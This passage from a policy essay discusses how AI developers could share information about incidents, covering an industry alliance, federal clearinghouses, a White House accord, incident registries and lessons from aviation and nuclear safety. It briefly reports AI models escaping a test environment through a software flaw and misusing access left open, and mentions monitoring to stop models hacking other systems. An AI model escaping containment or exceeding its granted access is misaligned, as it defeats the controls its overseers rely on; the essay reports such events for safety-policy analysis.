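SAFE's main weakness is its membership. The alliance launched on July 27 with 37 members, but Forkast noted that they did not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Nvidia told Axios that it had met very little resistance, but companies that don't train frontier models have less to reveal. Without the largest developers, SAFE would collect useful reports from companies that use AI agents but miss many of the failures that happen before a model's release.

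The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, modelled on the centres that other industries use for computer threats. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) describes a proposal to give AI the same federal status as industries such as energy, with the government's cybersecurity agency in the lead. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a centre where government and developers would pool what they know about people trying to misuse AI. These proposals mainly concern attacks and misuse by outsiders, so developers might still have no obvious place to share information about their own accidents.

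Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House announced in July, coordinates the repair of software flaws that AI models discover (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It could help with a flaw like the one OpenAI's models used to escape, because the software's maker can issue a patch. It is poorly suited to cases where a model misuses access that someone left open. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* said that there is no patch to issue for such a failure, and that near misses would be the most valuable thing to share because companies never publish them.

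Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary international pilot for reporting AI incidents on October 28. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to exchange. Wong wants to include near misses that existing laws do not cover, and failures that governments and businesses notice when using AI models. An earlier declaration by world leaders also called for shared reporting of serious incidents, but The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, had not signed it.

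### The White House accord and outside reviewers

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, partly to stop them from hacking into other systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors oversees the arrangement.

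The accord's signatories have several ways to learn from their own failures, but no duty to tell each other about them. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a company could describe an incident at those meetings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. If each company chooses its own, the findings may be hard to compare.

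Several companies could also hire the same auditor, which would then see faults that no single client could recognize as common. Irregular was in this position in July and warned its other clients within days. An auditor's contract could require it to disclose the cause of a serious fault without naming the client. Without such a clause, ordinary confidentiality terms might prevent it from warning anyone.

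Developers' own accounts of incidents remain the only channel known to have led another developer to search its records. OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search by publishing its account before finishing its investigation. Waiting would have allowed a fuller report but delayed Anthropic's search. However, developers choose what to disclose, and Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks. Reviewers such as METR can correct a developer's account if they have access to its records and the right to publish what they find.

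### What public registries record

Public databases can collect incidents in one place, but they cannot compel anyone to report. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm and near harm from the public. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Sidhu and colleagues found that such collections define and classify incidents differently, which makes them hard to combine. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

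In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present a database of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and act for people. They gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and a permanent number. The records show how much freedom the agent had, what tools it could use, how the failure began, what happened to any safeguards, and whether anyone suffered real harm. They leave a field blank when the source doesn't include that information.

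| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a laboratory | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a company or researcher | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A developer could use these records to improve its tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker triggers the failure. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for the 92 recorded failures that involved no attacker.

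The registry also shows how few near misses become public. Only five of those 92 safety failures caused no real harm. By contrast, aircraft came close to one another thousands of times around Washington National Airport before the 2025 collision. Near misses with AI agents are probably common too, but companies have little reason to announce them, and journalists have little reason to cover them.

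Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures do not measure how often agents fail, because they include only published events and nobody knows how many times agents ran without trouble. Even the company responsible may not notice some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A registry built from public sources can miss both the failures nobody noticed and those a company kept private.

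### Four reasons to keep quiet

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and regulators might suspect that developers who discuss unreleased models are coordinating their launches. The Forum therefore restricts what members may discuss and what they may do with the information. These limits should protect a warning about a fault in a logging program, but they may not protect an agreement to delay a product until everyone has fixed the fault. Congress could exempt the sharing of safety information, as it did for information about computer threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, while leaving agreements on prices and releases subject to the ordinary rules.

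Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold the complete record of an incident, which could reveal how a developer trains its models or what it plans to release. But competitors seldom need all of it. The SAFE draft suggests publishing reusable tests and rules for detecting a problem. In the hypothetical case, the developer could share a short program that checks whether a logging service accepts outside connections. Competitors could use it to find what to repair while learning almost nothing about the model.

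Some details would also help attackers. If a model escapes through an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw publicly right away could put every user of that software at risk. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a patch is available. Developers could do the same and meanwhile warn each other to watch for unexpected connections. The Forum also plans to share some tools privately because they are too sensitive to publish.

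Lawsuits are harder to deal with because the facts that help a competitor may also help a victim prove negligence. SAFE would offer its members no legal protection. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says companies considering Gold Eagle face similar questions about liability and confidentiality. A law could keep reports to SAFE out of court, as American law does with the NTSB's conclusions, while still letting victims obtain the original records.

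Governments also need some reports that have consequences, so shielding every report would be a mistake. The Forum recommends keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will say less to each other if a conversation can trigger a legal duty. That is a good reason not to treat a discussion among engineers as a formal notice, but telling competitors first should not remove a company's existing duty to report an event to the state. Arnold and Llerena propose making compulsory reports less risky for companies by letting them combine reports and remove names, although this protects them less when there are so few frontier developers.

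### Whether aviation and nuclear power are good models

A shared report on an AI incident might give competitors the wrong cause. Investigators could examine the DC-10's cargo door and see why it opened, but nobody can yet read a trained model's weights in the same way to see why it made a particular decision. The model's written explanation of its reasoning may also be misleading.

This is a limit, but many of the causes lie outside the model. Engineers can establish whether a test had an internet connection, who was supposed to close it and why no alarm sounded. They can also rerun a model under changed conditions, as Anthropic did, which air accident investigators cannot do with a crew. Both depend on developers keeping detailed records, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not preserve enough.

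AI products also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. Airlines may fly one model for decades, so a repair stays useful for years. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, a 15-day wait for a report takes up about an eighth of the model's time in use, and a 90-day wait for a final report takes up three-quarters. California's annual summary could arrive after the developer has replaced its main model several times.

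AI models are replaced quickly, which makes aviation's slower procedures a poor guide but strengthens the case for early warnings. Developers should expect advice about one model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, and test each new model again. But they may keep the same testing company, logging program and rules for outside access through several releases, so a lesson about how to seal a test environment can stay useful for years.

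The third objection is that an industry body would have little power over a frontier AI developer once it had expelled it. INPO can press a nuclear operator to change because the operator needs a government licence and insurance. Frontier AI developers have no comparable licence or common insurer, and the White House accord doesn't provide one.

NASA's reporting system attracts reports without such power, and a similar system for AI companies could begin with near misses. It would be weaker at getting anyone to act on the reports, as the Washington collision showed in aviation. To encourage developers to act, large customers could require a developer to join an exchange before buying its models, and testing companies could refuse to test models for developers that ignored a known fault.

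The US government also has power over AI developers even though it doesn't license them. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" because the two sides had to invent the rules as they went. Congress could let the government use that power to enforce a narrower duty, such as requiring developers to check for a serious weakness within a fixed time after another developer reports it.
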